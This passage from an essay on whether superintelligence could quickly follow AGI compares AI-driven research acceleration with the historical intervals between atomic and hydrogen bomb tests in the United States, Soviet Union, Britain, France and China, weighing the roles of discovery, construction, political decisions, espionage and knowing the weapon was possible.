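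The companies are certainly adopting AI assistance. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, but METR has tried to measure progress too. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved in one year by as much as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR stressed that the estimate was substantially uncertain, and Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the most useful evidence. A doubling, if real, contradicts the idea that AI assistance changes nothing inside a laboratory, but Aschenbrenner's forecast needs about a tenfold gain.

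The reply has two limits. Laboratories pay for computing power partly from sales, so customers who adopt slowly could eventually slow research too. And if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that strong AGI needs real-world feedback, adoption becomes part of development. The AI Futures Project answers that the amount of feedback needed depends on how efficiently an AI learns. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and it sees no obvious reason a machine couldn't learn as quickly. That is a fair objection to a fixed speed limit, but it does not show that AI will learn that efficiently soon.

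### The questions in dispute

Six factual questions separate these views from the forecast of superintelligence within a year of AGI.

- What filled the years between the atomic and hydrogen bombs? If physicists lacked an idea, AI that produces ideas could shorten a similar wait. Extra researchers would have helped less with building factories, and hardly at all with a president's decision.
- Does knowing that something is possible make it quicker to achieve? The first developer of superintelligence will not have that knowledge.
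- How often do major successors arrive at all? The hydrogen bomb is a famous example because it worked, and a list of famous examples leaves out the successors that never came.
- Do rivals usually repeat the first step before the leader takes the second? The answer affects how much power a short successor interval would give the leader, and Christiano suspects that even a two-year nuclear lead would not have been decisive.
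- How quickly have successors followed earlier breakthroughs within AI? Grace's objection to the bomb does not apply to this evidence, though Kapoor and Narayanan would want to know whether the successors did useful work or only scored well on tests.
- Does AI shorten the wait for its own successor, and by how much? The fast forecast depends most heavily on this answer. Both camps accept that AI already speeds up parts of the research, but they disagree about whether the remaining parts will hold back the whole.

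## Was the time spent on discovery, on building or on waiting for a decision?

Two dates divide the 87 months between the first American atomic test and the first hydrogen bomb test. On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. On 9 March 1951 the physicist Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam issued a secret report describing the idea that made the weapon possible, now called the Teller–Ulam concept.

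| Main activity | From | To | Months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-priority research, then a decision | 16 July 1945 | 31 January 1950 | 54 | 62% |
| Search for a design that would work | 31 January 1950 | 9 March 1951 | 13 | 15% |
| Detailed design, construction and test | 9 March 1951 | 1 November 1952 | 20 | 23% |

The date of the idea is slightly arbitrary. The National Security Archive's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program Sheds Light* (2015) reports that Teller said in 1979 that he had the answer by December 1950. He added an important second part in April 1951, so the search lasted between 10 and 14 months. Whichever date is used, building took around a quarter of the total time, and well over half had passed before Truman's announcement.

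### 54 months at low priority

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, had people working on the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, from its opening in 1943. But the atomic bomb had to come first, so the laboratory soon moved almost everyone to that. Most of them left when the war ended. Hans Bethe, the physicist who had led the laboratory's Theoretical Division, recalls in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (1982) that the division shrank from over thirty scientists to eight in 1946. Edward Teller offered to stay if Los Alamos would either take on the Super in earnest or plan for twelve atomic tests a year. The laboratory could do neither (it first managed twelve tests in 1951), and he left.

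Work on the Super continued, mostly on paper. In *Teller's Technical Nemeses*, the historian Anne Fitzpatrick blames the slow pace mainly on a lack of computers. In 1945 and 1946, Los Alamos ran a simplified version of the problem on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, but learned very little. John von Neumann estimated that a full calculation by hand would take 100 people four years.

Fitzpatrick gives computers less weight in the *Conclusion* of her dissertation, *Igniting the Light Elements*, where she describes several shortages at once. The army had built Los Alamos as a temporary town, so it had too little housing for new staff. The project had no deadline and no military order behind it. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over American nuclear weapons in 1947, didn't tell the military bodies it worked with about the research. Designers also expected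 the Super to need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that reactors could make only in place of plutonium. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, estimate that for each kilogram of tritium, the country gave up enough plutonium for more than a dozen atomic bombs.

In 1953 a congressional committee asked the leading scientists how much of this time the United States could have saved. Teller answered that the country had lost four years and five months, the entire period from September 1945 to Truman's decision. John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who had joined the project in 1950, also thought the project could have been four years further along. Enrico Fermi and the laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, gave less drastic answers. Bethe wrote in his 1954 account that no years had been lost.

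Bethe names four requirements for a hydrogen bomb: the right idea, a large enough team, highly efficient atomic bombs and fast computers. The idea came in early 1951. The Theoretical Division doubled in size between 1949 and 1951, good enough atomic bombs arrived in 1950 or 1951, and adequate computers followed in 1951 and 1952. Since all four arrived within about two years, getting one early would not have saved much time. An earlier crash programme would also have worked on the wrong design, because that was the only design anybody took seriously.

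Neither man was a neutral witness. Bethe wrote to defend Los Alamos against a hostile book, and Teller didn't tell the committee that he had left the laboratory in 1946 or that he had suggested postponing work on the Super for two years in 1947. Bethe's list also has a weak point, because the Soviet Union designed its first fusion device without fast computers. And a government that wanted the weapon in 1946 could have paid for more staff and quicker work on atomic bombs. An earlier order would probably have saved some time, but far less than Teller's four years and five months.

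### Five months of argument

No president had faced a choice about the hydrogen bomb until the Soviet atomic test of August 1949. The decision took only the last five of the 54 months.

The test came as a shock, and several officials and scientists, including Teller, wanted to respond by building the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, a panel chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war. The eight members present met on 29 and 30 October. General Advisory Committee (1949) favoured making more nuclear material, developing atomic bombs for battlefield use and continuing work on boosted bombs, but all eight members opposed an all-out effort on the Super. Six wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally because it "might become a weapon of genocide". The other two, Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite other countries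 to make the same pledge.

Their objections were partly technical, but they gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. In November, the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman the five commissioners' views in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949). They estimated that the weapon would take at least three years to develop and thought the Soviet Union could probably do it in about the same time. Three commissioners advised against going ahead. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and proceed if that failed. Strauss's separate *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) pressed for the highest priority and argued that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back.

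Truman sided with Strauss, but in mild language. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he directs the commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. Hirsch and Mathews say the order for an all-out programme came in a second directive about six weeks later. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British team, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, and they think his confession influenced the second directive.

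The commissioners' estimate closely matched the date of the Mike test, which came almost exactly three years later, but they had made it for a different design. Everyone in the debate had the original Super in mind, and within a year of Truman's announcement the people working on it had found that it wouldn't work.

### The plan fails and a new idea arrives

Bethe visited Los Alamos around 1 April 1950, tried to defend the advisers' position and met "almost universal hostility". The staff were enthusiastic and working fast. Meanwhile, Ulam had decided on his own to check the old calculations. He and a colleague, Cornelius Everett, used slide rules and hand calculators, and found that the Super needed far more tritium than Teller's group had assumed. That summer Ulam and Fermi also found that even if the designers could ignite the fuel, it would probably go out.

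By the end of the year, von Neumann's results from ENIAC agreed with them. Bethe concluded in a secret 1952 history, which Hirsch and Mathews obtained, that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong". He recalled that Teller proposed one complicated fix after another and still had no solution in January 1951. Then Ulam, who was thinking about how to improve atomic bombs, saw a way to apply the same approach to the hydrogen bomb. Teller changed the method, and the two of them wrote it up in March.

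Bethe found the new concept about as surprising as the discovery of fission. He thought no amount of work on the old design would have led to it, and he warned that it would be folly to count on such miracles. In his 1952 history, he called it the result of "a series of accidents". One accident occurred while Los Alamos was preparing an experiment for the spring of 1951. The designers had three possible mechanisms and happened to pick the one that later helped Teller see how Ulam's idea could work.

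The Russian weapons scientist German Goncharov (1997), in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union*, makes the idea look less miraculous. He points out that Fuchs and von Neumann had filed a patent in May 1946 on a scheme that contained one of its main ingredients. Teller later wondered why nobody had thought of the idea sooner. Goncharov answers that nobody could yet do the mathematics needed to develop the 1946 scheme.

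The discovery is also hard to separate from the decision. Los Alamos planned that experiment in response to the Soviet test and Truman's order, so without the crash programme Teller might not have had the mechanism in mind. But Ulam's half of the idea came from ordinary work on atomic bombs, which would have gone on anyway.

Unlike the new idea, the failure of the Super could have been discovered earlier. Bethe said in 1989 that Ulam's calculations "could have been done earlier", because the data already existed. The physicist Richard Garwin said the same of some vital measurements, and suspected that people, perhaps including Teller, preferred optimistic assumptions. Part of the 13 months was therefore spent finding out something that a few careful people could have established in the late 1940s.

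### Twenty months of building

Once the idea existed, the work became predictable. Kenneth Ford, then a graduate student on the project, writes in *Building the H Bomb* that the idea caused "vibrations, but no earthquake". Still, by June everyone in the Theoretical Division was talking about it. Oppenheimer's committee now supported the project and recommended more money than Los Alamos had asked for.

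In September 1951 the laboratory set a test date of 1 November 1952. Teller thought the test should be four to six months earlier, disliked how the laboratory was organising the work, and left again. More than half the laboratory's development work went into hydrogen weapons. A second group at Princeton calculated how the fuel would burn, using whatever computers it could get time on, including one still on the factory floor in Philadelphia. The designers solved serious problems that came up in early 1952 and finished the theoretical design in June. The test took place on the planned day. Bethe put the achievement in the same class as the laboratory's wartime work.

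Much of the delay between Mike and a practical weapon was spent waiting for material rather than for a new idea. Mike burned a liquid fuel that needed heavy refrigeration equipment. The designers already knew of a solid fuel that didn't, but the country had no plant to make it. Goncharov dates the start of the plant's construction at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to May 1952 and its full operation to the middle of 1953. The United States didn't have enough of the fuel to test lighter bombs until the spring of 1954, and it first dropped one from an aircraft in May 1956.

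### The Soviet bomb of 1953 or the one of 1955

The Soviet Union tested its single-stage device on 12 August 1953, about 47 months after its first atomic test, and its staged bomb on 22 November 1955, after about 75 months. Which of the two counts as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb has been partly a political question ever since. Wellerstein and Geist (2017) explain in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that Americans were already quarrelling over whether Oppenheimer and others had delayed the American programme. If the 1953 device was a real hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry, the Soviet Union had arguably pulled ahead and Teller's complaints looked justified.

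Bethe led the American panel that analysed the radioactive debris, and he later called the device "a big boosted fission weapon". Fusion supplied only about 20% of its energy, but Wellerstein and Geist give the same share for Mike. J. Carson Mark, a senior Los Alamos designer, said, "Want to call that a hydrogen bomb? Well, why not?" The Soviet leadership also called it a hydrogen bomb. Soviet designers planned a version with more than four times the yield and had it ready by August 1955, but dropped it when the staged bomb worked.

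The later date is the better comparison with Mike. The 1953 device released 400 kilotons, slightly less than the best American fission bomb, so it was no more powerful than a very good atomic bomb. The staged bomb released 1.6 megatons even after its designers deliberately reduced its yield, and they could make the next one much bigger.

The Soviet interval also splits into stages, but less clearly. Herbert York, a physicist who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1950s, writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that both countries began high-priority programmes in late 1949 or early 1950. By 1949, Soviet physicists had written down the two main ideas behind the 1953 device, so they seem to have spent most of the 47 months on calculation and construction. The first known Soviet record of the staged idea is a short memo from January 1954 by Yakov Zel'dovich and Andrei Sakharov.

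| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| High-priority programme begins | January 1950 | late 1949 or early 1950 |
| First record of the staged idea | March 1951 | January 1954 |
| First staged test | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| From programme to idea | 13 months | about 4 years |
| From idea to test | 20 months | 22 months |

The two countries took almost the same time to turn the staged idea into a bomb, but the Soviet Union took nearly four times as long to come up with it. Two cases can't establish a rule, and the Soviet search was shorter than the four years suggest, because the designers spent most of that time on a different bomb they expected to be good enough. Wellerstein and Geist suspect that working on this other bomb helped. The problem that limited the 1953 device was close to the one the staged idea solved, and the January 1954 memo appears to build directly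 on the older design.

### What the spies supplied

Soviet spies supplied much less for the hydrogen bomb than they had for the atomic bomb. Fuchs left Los Alamos in June 1946, almost five years before Teller and Ulam's report. He described the original Super in detail, but Bethe remarked that if the Soviet Union had followed his information "we can only be happy", because it would have wasted a lot of effort.

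Teller disagreed. He argued that the old and new designs were closer than Bethe allowed, and that Fuchs had worked on the ingredient that later mattered. He was right about Fuchs, and Soviet archives confirm that Fuchs gave the Soviets his work with von Neumann. But Wellerstein and Geist find no sign that it led to either the 1953 device or the staged bomb. Both Soviet and American designers had the ingredient for years without seeing its use.

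The spies did give early warning. Goncharov reports that Soviet intelligence obtained specific information about the Super in September 1945, along with data on tritium that no one published for another three and a half years. The following month, the *Times* of London reported a British-based physicist's claim that a far more powerful bomb was possible. Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet atomic project, then had a physicist question Niels Bohr in Copenhagen about such a bomb. Bohr was dismissive, but by December Soviet scientists had reported on fusion to the project's technical council, and a small group began theoretical work in June 1946.

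Some writers suspect a second spy. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) describes one book that places an unidentified Soviet agent at Los Alamos, a case historians consider sketchy but worth investigating. Wellerstein and Geist reject the idea. They reason that the Soviet security services would have enjoyed taking credit for Sakharov's bomb if they could, because he later became a famous dissident.

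Documents published later suggest that the Soviet Union did not learn the most important fact about the new design from Mike's fallout. Even after Soviet scientists had their own staged design, they were unsure whether the American bombs worked on the same principle, which would be odd if they had learned it from the fallout. Hirsch and Mathews had proposed this source, which required no spy, because Mike scattered debris around the world and a skilled laboratory could have worked out the fact from it. Bethe thought this was probably how the Soviet Union learned it, though he admitted he couldn't prove it.

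### York's alternative histories

*In any light*, by Galison and Bernstein, quotes an October 1945 letter in which Teller told Fermi that if the hydrogen bomb was possible, people could only "retard its completion by some years". York asks what the United States would have lost by such a delay. He imagines that Truman follows Oppenheimer's advice in January 1950 and the country improves its atomic bombs instead, while the Soviet Union ignores the gesture and continues its own hydrogen bomb work.

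In what York calls the worst plausible world, the Soviet Union still tests its staged bomb in November 1955, but its August 1953 test has already alarmed the United States into starting a crash programme. York expects that programme to move at least as fast as the real one, with better computers and more experience of boosted bombs, and to reach a test between September 1955 and April 1956. The two countries would have been about level. A lead of a few months for either would have mattered little, since it usually takes years to get from a first test to a large stockpile, and the United States had more factories.

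York thinks it more likely that, without Mike, Soviet designers would not have known that anything much better than their 1953 device was possible, and would have needed until 1957 or 1958 to build it. The United States would then still have tested first. There was also a small chance that leaders more interested in limiting arms would have come to power before either country built the weapon. York concludes that the risk of waiting was low, and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would have offset most of it.

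The later evidence about the Soviet program weakens part of this argument. If Soviet designers reached the staged idea mainly through their own work, York's worst plausible world becomes rather likely. His reassurance then depends on the United States finding the idea as quickly after 1953 as it had after 1950. Better computers would have sped up the calculations but could not guarantee the idea. If the search had taken longer, the Soviet Union might have been the only country with the weapon for a year or two. York's backup argument still holds even then, because the Soviet Union would have faced hundreds of American atomic bombs, including the 500-kiloton type.

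### Was the second step quick once someone wanted it?

The United States carried out the Mike test 33 months after Truman's announcement. That is the best evidence that a second step goes quickly once a government wants it, but the Soviet Union wanted a hydrogen bomb just as much from about the same date and took nearly six years to test a staged one.

The American figure also leaves out useful work from before 1950. By the time Truman decided, Los Alamos had improved its atomic bombs, started to rebuild its staff and finished most of the mathematical preparation for the big calculations. Bethe thought that if the idea had come a few years earlier, turning it into a bomb would have taken considerably longer. A government that had ordered the weapon in 1946 would have had to do all this work after giving the order, so the time from decision to test would have been much longer.

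### Could anyone have scheduled the idea?

The dates support Bethe on this point. In January 1951 Los Alamos didn't know whether a hydrogen bomb would ever work, and Bethe had joined the project partly hoping to prove that it wouldn't. By September the laboratory could give the exact date of a test fourteen months away.

Even an idea that nobody can schedule may come soon. Bethe wrote in 1952 that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had taken a similar course, and within two years Zel'dovich and Sakharov had written down much the same idea. They knew by then that the Americans had set off an enormous explosion, which may have encouraged them to keep looking. Even so, the second discovery suggests that good physicists who worked on the problem long enough were fairly likely to solve it.

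This matters for Aschenbrenner's forecast, which relies on a huge supply of automated researchers. At Los Alamos, extra research labour would have helped most with calculation. Two people with slide rules found the main fault in the Super within months, and with von Neumann's hundred human calculators the laboratory could have settled the question before Truman had to decide. More people might not have found the right idea sooner, since Ulam reached it while working on a different problem. A large automated workforce would have had to work on many unpromising questions to improve the odds of finding it. It could also have done little to speed up construction of the fuel plant at Oak Ridge, which took about a year.

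## Does knowing that it can be done shorten the second step?

Seven countries say they have tested both atomic and hydrogen bombs. The American Mike test of November 1952 showed that a hydrogen bomb could work. The Soviet Union learned this about halfway between its own first atomic and hydrogen bomb tests, Britain a month after its first atomic test, and France and China long before their first atomic tests. If such knowledge saves much time, these four countries should have gone from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb test faster than the United States did.

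| Country | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Interval | Other dates in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 87 months | |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 75 months | 47 months, to the single-stage device of 1953 |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 8 November 1957 | 61 months | 55 months, to a test in May 1957 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 102 months | |
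| China | 16 October 1964 | 17 June 1967 | 32 months | 26 months, to a reduced-yield test in December 1966 |
| India | 18 May 1974 | 11 May 1998 (disputed) | 24 years | |
| North Korea | 9 October 2006 | 3 September 2017 (its own claim) | 131 months | 111 months, to an earlier claim in January 2016 |

The intervals get shorter from the United States to the Soviet Union to Britain, as expected if each country learned from the ones before it. But France took 15 months longer than the United States, which had nobody to learn from, and China took less than a third as long as France. Both France and China knew that three other countries had succeeded, so this knowledge cannot explain the difference between them.

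### India and North Korea

India took 24 years mostly because it chose not to test. It exploded one device in 1974, which it described as peaceful, and did not test again until 1998. It then announced that it had tested a hydrogen bomb with a yield of 45 kilotons. Some foreign analysts put the yield closer to 30 kilotons and doubt that it was a hydrogen bomb. Indian scientists reply that they kept the yield low on purpose, and Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, found their claim believable.

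North Korea first announced a hydrogen bomb test in January 2016, but the seismic shock was about as strong as that from its 2013 atomic test, and many scientists abroad doubted the claim. The test of September 2017 was far larger, with later estimates of 250 to over 300 kilotons. A boosted fission bomb can also reach that yield, so the size of the explosion does not prove that the device was a hydrogen bomb. The start of the interval is also uncertain. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, treats the 2006 test as a failure and counts the 2009 test as the first success, which would shorten the interval to a little over eight years.

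With so much doubt about whether and when these two countries succeeded, only the other five are much use for comparing speeds.

### China started before its first atomic test

Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, reconstructs the Chinese programme from memoirs and official histories. In June 1959 the Soviet Union broke a promise to supply China with a model atomic bomb. The minister in charge of the nuclear industry realised that the Soviets would not share the hydrogen bomb either. He expected its theory to take so long that work on it had to start before the atomic bomb was finished. In December 1960 a physics institute set up a separate group for the theory, so that the atomic bomb designers could concentrate on their own work. Yu Min, who later found the key idea, joined the following month, and the group grew to nearly 40 people.

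Counted from December 1960, China took 78 months to reach its hydrogen bomb test of June 1967, and 46 of those months came before its first atomic test. Britain was faster, taking about 40 months from its decision to build a hydrogen bomb, even though it knew little about fusion when it started. China was still faster than the United States and the Soviet Union, which each took about nine and a half years after small groups began theoretical work in 1943 and 1946 respectively.

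Those two countries also started thinking about the hydrogen bomb before they had an atomic one, so an early start cannot by itself explain China's record. China stood out for how little time it lost after its atomic test. Within three weeks, Premier Zhou Enlai asked when the hydrogen bomb would be ready. The minister said three to five years, and Zhou replied that five was too many. Mao thought even three was too slow. In January 1965 the ministry merged the theory group with the weapons designers, and in February it set a target of 1968. The minister chose that year because it would make China the fastest of the nuclear powers.

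The Chinese scientists knew little more than that a hydrogen bomb was possible. The weapons designers started in 1963 from an incomplete Soviet model of the kind tested in 1953, and spent about a year finding out that it could not lead to a hydrogen bomb. They also borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from the Beijing library, but found only one relevant sentence, which mentioned Edward Teller's "brilliant idea" without explaining it. Photographs of missiles in foreign magazines were slightly more useful, because the missiles' shape persuaded one senior scientist that the Soviet model was the wrong sort of design.

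By July 1965 the designers had rejected everything they had tried, and their leaders fell back on a plan for a very large boosted bomb. In late September Yu Min and more than 50 colleagues went to Shanghai to work on it using a computer there. A programmer entered the wrong quantity of fuel and got a calculated yield of three megatons. The result was worthless, but the group learned from the mistake what to concentrate on. On 29 October Yu Min described a new approach to a colleague during an evening walk, and the first calculations, three days later, matched his expectations. Like Ulam, he had found the staged idea while officially working on a different bomb.

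China tested a reduced version of its hydrogen bomb in December 1966, with a yield of 122 kilotons. Many Chinese experts count this as the country's first hydrogen bomb test, while Western writers usually count the 3.3-megaton test six months later. The programme's leaders had planned that larger test for October 1967. In January 1967, one of them guessed that France might test a hydrogen bomb that year, although French scientists did not yet have a workable design. The leaders therefore moved the test forward to 1 July, and "being ahead of France" became a slogan.

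Zhang says that China did all this without foreign help. That seems fair for the idea itself, since the Soviet model misled the designers. But in 1958, before the break between the two countries, Soviet experts had helped design a plant to make the fusion fuel. The United States still lacked that kind of plant in 1951.

### Britain waited 21 months to decide

Peden (2009) points out in *The hydrogen bomb, the economy and decolonisation, 1954–1969* that the American hydrogen bomb test came less than a month after Britain's first atomic test. So for almost all of the 61 months between its own first atomic and hydrogen bomb tests, Britain knew that a hydrogen bomb would work. Even so, Churchill's government did not decide to build one until the summer of 1954, after the United States had tested versions that an aircraft could carry. Britain spent the remaining 40 months developing its bomb.

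National prestige was an important reason for the decision, according to RUSI's *A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy*, and ministers also hoped that hydrogen bombs would let them spend less on conventional forces. These motives made it very important to achieve a yield in the megaton range. History Hit's *Operation Grapple* reports that in 1955 the prime minister, Anthony Eden, agreed that if the scientists made too little progress, Britain would explode an extremely large fission bomb and try to pass it off as a hydrogen bomb.

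That plan makes the tests of May and June 1957 hard to classify. Newspapers announced a British hydrogen bomb, but London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* shows that reporters wrote up the 31 May test in advance, from an official briefing. Key Military's *Did Britain Dupe the World?* traces the accusation of fakery to that 1992 article, in which Norman Dombey and Eric Grove suggested that all three bombs were actually powerful atomic bombs. This probably goes too far for the 15 May test, because its fusion stage supplied much of the energy even though it did not work as planned. Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear* calls the 1.8-megaton November 1957 test the first successful British hydrogen bomb, so 61 months is the safer figure.

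The United States also let Britain see some data on fallout from other countries' tests. The data may have been useful, but the British seem to have worked out the design themselves.

### France went six years without an order

French weapons scientists expected to go straight on to the hydrogen bomb after their atomic test of February 1960. Pierre Billaud, who from 1962 to 1966 ran Limeil, the laboratory that designed France's nuclear weapons, recalls in *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) that the Defence Ministry refused every request for money. The war in Algeria was expensive, and the armed forces wanted ordinary atomic warheads for bombers, land missiles and submarines. In 1962 a minister mentioned 1970 as a possible date for a hydrogen bomb test. President Charles de Gaulle wondered whether it could be sooner, but added that "these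 types of things take a lot of time".

De Gaulle became much less patient once he realised that China might get there first. On 10 January 1966 he told the minister for research, Alain Peyrefitte, that he wanted a hydrogen bomb test by 1968 at the latest. By then, 71 of the 102 months between France's first atomic test and its first hydrogen bomb test had passed. The prime minister, Georges Pompidou, did not share his concern. That September he asked Peyrefitte, "What does it matter anyway?"

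Billaud's team knew far more in 1965 than Los Alamos had in the late 1940s. They knew that hydrogen bombs worked, what fuel they used, and roughly the size, weight and yield of the American weapons in Europe. They also had much better computers. But the information was so cryptic, Billaud writes, that the team did not know what to do with it. They began with the same mistaken approach as the countries before them. France also had no means of collecting fallout from other countries' tests, which Billaud regretted.

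Billaud thought of part of the answer in late 1965 but could not convince the scientists who worked for him. When de Gaulle visited Limeil in January 1966, Billaud declined to promise a test date, and by the spring he had lost his post. A year later he set out his proposal in a long report, which started a round of discussions. In early April 1967 a young engineer, Michel Carayol, supplied the missing piece in a very short note. The result was the same staged idea, 15 months after de Gaulle's order. Hardly anyone saw the note's importance, and Billaud admits that he did not react well either.

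### How much did the British hint help?

Carayol's note went almost unused until September 1967. Early that month about twenty scientists and engineers who had worked on the problem met and planned three tests for the following summer, only one of which would use Carayol's design. Two weeks later the French military attaché in London arrived with technical information from Sir William Cook, who had directed Britain's hydrogen bomb research in the 1950s. The deputy head of the French programme saw at once that it confirmed Carayol's design. Within days the programme dropped the other two. France tested one bomb successfully in August 1968 and another in September.

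Billaud thinks the hint saved only one or two months, because Carayol's design was already on the test schedule and calculations would soon have shown that the other designs were poor. He adds that without Carayol's note the French would have struggled to understand the hint and might have suspected a trick.

Billaud has a stake in the question, because he helped invent the bomb and disputes the claims of Robert Dautray, a physicist whom Peyrefitte brought in and who later became known as its father. Even by Billaud's account, the hint may have had a larger effect. He suspects that without it the French would have tried the idea on a small scale before risking a megaton test, and any trouble with the small test could have delayed the large one into another year. But even a year's delay would not change the order of events, because a French scientist had the idea five months before the hint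 arrived.

The reason for the hint is also uncertain. Billaud and Journé have almost no doubt that Cook acted with his government's approval. They think Britain wanted something to bargain with, since de Gaulle was blocking its entry into the Common Market.

### Comparing the countries from the moment they committed themselves

Much of the variation disappears if we count from when each government made the hydrogen bomb a priority. China then took 28 months to reach its full-scale test, France 31 and Britain about 40. Their average is 33 months, the same as the United States took after Truman's announcement. On this evidence, countries that knew a hydrogen bomb was possible were on average no faster than the United States, which did not know. The Soviet Union took nearly six years, but it spent most of that time on its 1953 device, and for about the first half of those years no one had tested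 a hydrogen bomb.

Knowing that the weapon works should help most with the search for a design, but there is little sign that it helped there either. The search took about nine months in China and 15 in France, compared with 13 in the United States. Getting from the idea to a megaton test took 19 months in China and 16 in France, slightly less than in the two countries that went before.

These comparisons may understate the benefit, however, because the later countries had less to work with. Only about twenty people worked on the problem in France, while hydrogen weapons took up more than half of the development work at Los Alamos. The Shanghai computer was so unreliable that physicists had to check its results by hand. If knowing that the bomb was possible let these poorer programmes keep up with the American one, the benefit was large. But France had better computers than Los Alamos, and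 China's nine-month search followed four years of theoretical work. Three countries are too few to separate these influences.

Material mattered less to the timing in China than it had in the United States. China expected to have no plutonium until 1968, and without it the boosted bomb that the Shanghai group was designing could not reach a megaton. Yu Min's idea led to a better design that did not require China to wait for plutonium.

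Hints helped surprisingly little, and the most detailed one, the Soviet model, delayed China by about a year. Facts about finished weapons were more useful for judging designs than for inventing them. The French, for example, could see that their bulky early designs were nothing like the American warheads in Europe, and that Carayol's design was a better match.

The clearest effect of other countries' success was to give governments a reason to pay for the second step. Britain made its decision just after the American tests of 1954. China set its target date to beat the older nuclear powers' times, and de Gaulle reversed his policy because of China. The long French delay shows how much such a reason could matter.

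Knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible seems to have saved the later nuclear powers much less than years of work once a government was committed to building one. The British, Chinese and French cases therefore deserve some weight as comparisons for the first superintelligence. If that knowledge had saved years, only the American interval would be a fair comparison.

### Later atomic bomb projects were slower

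More countries have tried to build a first atomic bomb, so those programmes provide a larger sample. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, finds that every later programme he could date took longer than the American one, which took about three years. Soviet scientists took four years, even though they had a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs and tried to copy it. Britain also tried to copy it, with help from scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and took five. In 1944 British planners expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

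MacKenzie argues that much of the skill needed to build a bomb is tacit, meaning that people cannot fully write it down. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi compare it to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions. Each new team has to develop this skill itself, even if it has the plans. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a complete, tested design, yet Pakistan needed several years to make part of it work.

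Some evidence does suggest that knowing helps. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s exercise in which young physicists with no access to secrets produced a bomb design after three years of part-time work. One of them said their big advantage over the pioneers was that "we knew it could work". But they only had to design the bomb on paper, so they avoided the practical work that had held up the Soviet and British copies.

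Hymans counts 17 countries that made a definite decision to build an atomic bomb, and measures the time from that decision to a first successful test or, in a few cases, an untested working weapon. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, and they took about 17 years on average. Iran's was unresolved when he wrote. Many experts had expected later projects to do better. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or fifteen years even fairly unindustrialised countries would find bombs easy to produce.

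The 17-year average is fragile because it comes from only three countries: Pakistan took 18 years, South Africa five and North Korea 29. South Africa was faster than the average early project. Six of the ten later projects ended without a bomb, which is stronger evidence than the average.

In a later article, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans blames political interference for the slowdown. He argues that successful projects let scientists and engineers run their own work, and that leaders in states with weak institutions tend to meddle, most of all when they badly want the bomb. He finds other explanations inadequate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had weak inspections until the early 1990s, by which time the slowdown was already plain. Money does not explain it either, because Iraq spent about a billion dollars and produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium. Most of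 the later countries had run research reactors before starting their weapons programs, so they did not lack basic experience.

His explanation is plausible but hard to test on this sample, because the most capable industrial countries went first and the later group was mostly weaker ones. Many of those worked in secret and depended on foreign suppliers, and better management might not have saved all of them. Still, the figures show that decades of public knowledge about atomic bombs were not enough to make them quick to build.

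Although Hymans studied only first bombs, the French and Chinese hydrogen bomb programmes fit his argument fairly well. Billaud complains that ministers harassed the French scientists and replaced their managers with people who knew little nuclear physics. He says that nobody argued about anything at the planning meeting of September 1967, largely because of this treatment. Billaud was one of the managers replaced, so he may exaggerate.

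China's leaders pressed their scientists hard too, and a deputy minister visited the theorists every week. But Nie Rongzhen, the marshal who oversaw the nuclear programme, put expertise ahead of political loyalty and liked to say, "As a manager, I am a servant." When Yu Min presented his idea in December 1965, about six weeks after that evening walk, the deputy minister immediately made it the main plan and kept the boosted bomb as a backup. Five months later, the Cultural Revolution began and threw much of Chinese science into chaos. Yu Min later said the quick decision had kept the Cultural Revolution from delaying the programme.

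## Do major successors usually arrive, and how long do the slow ones take?

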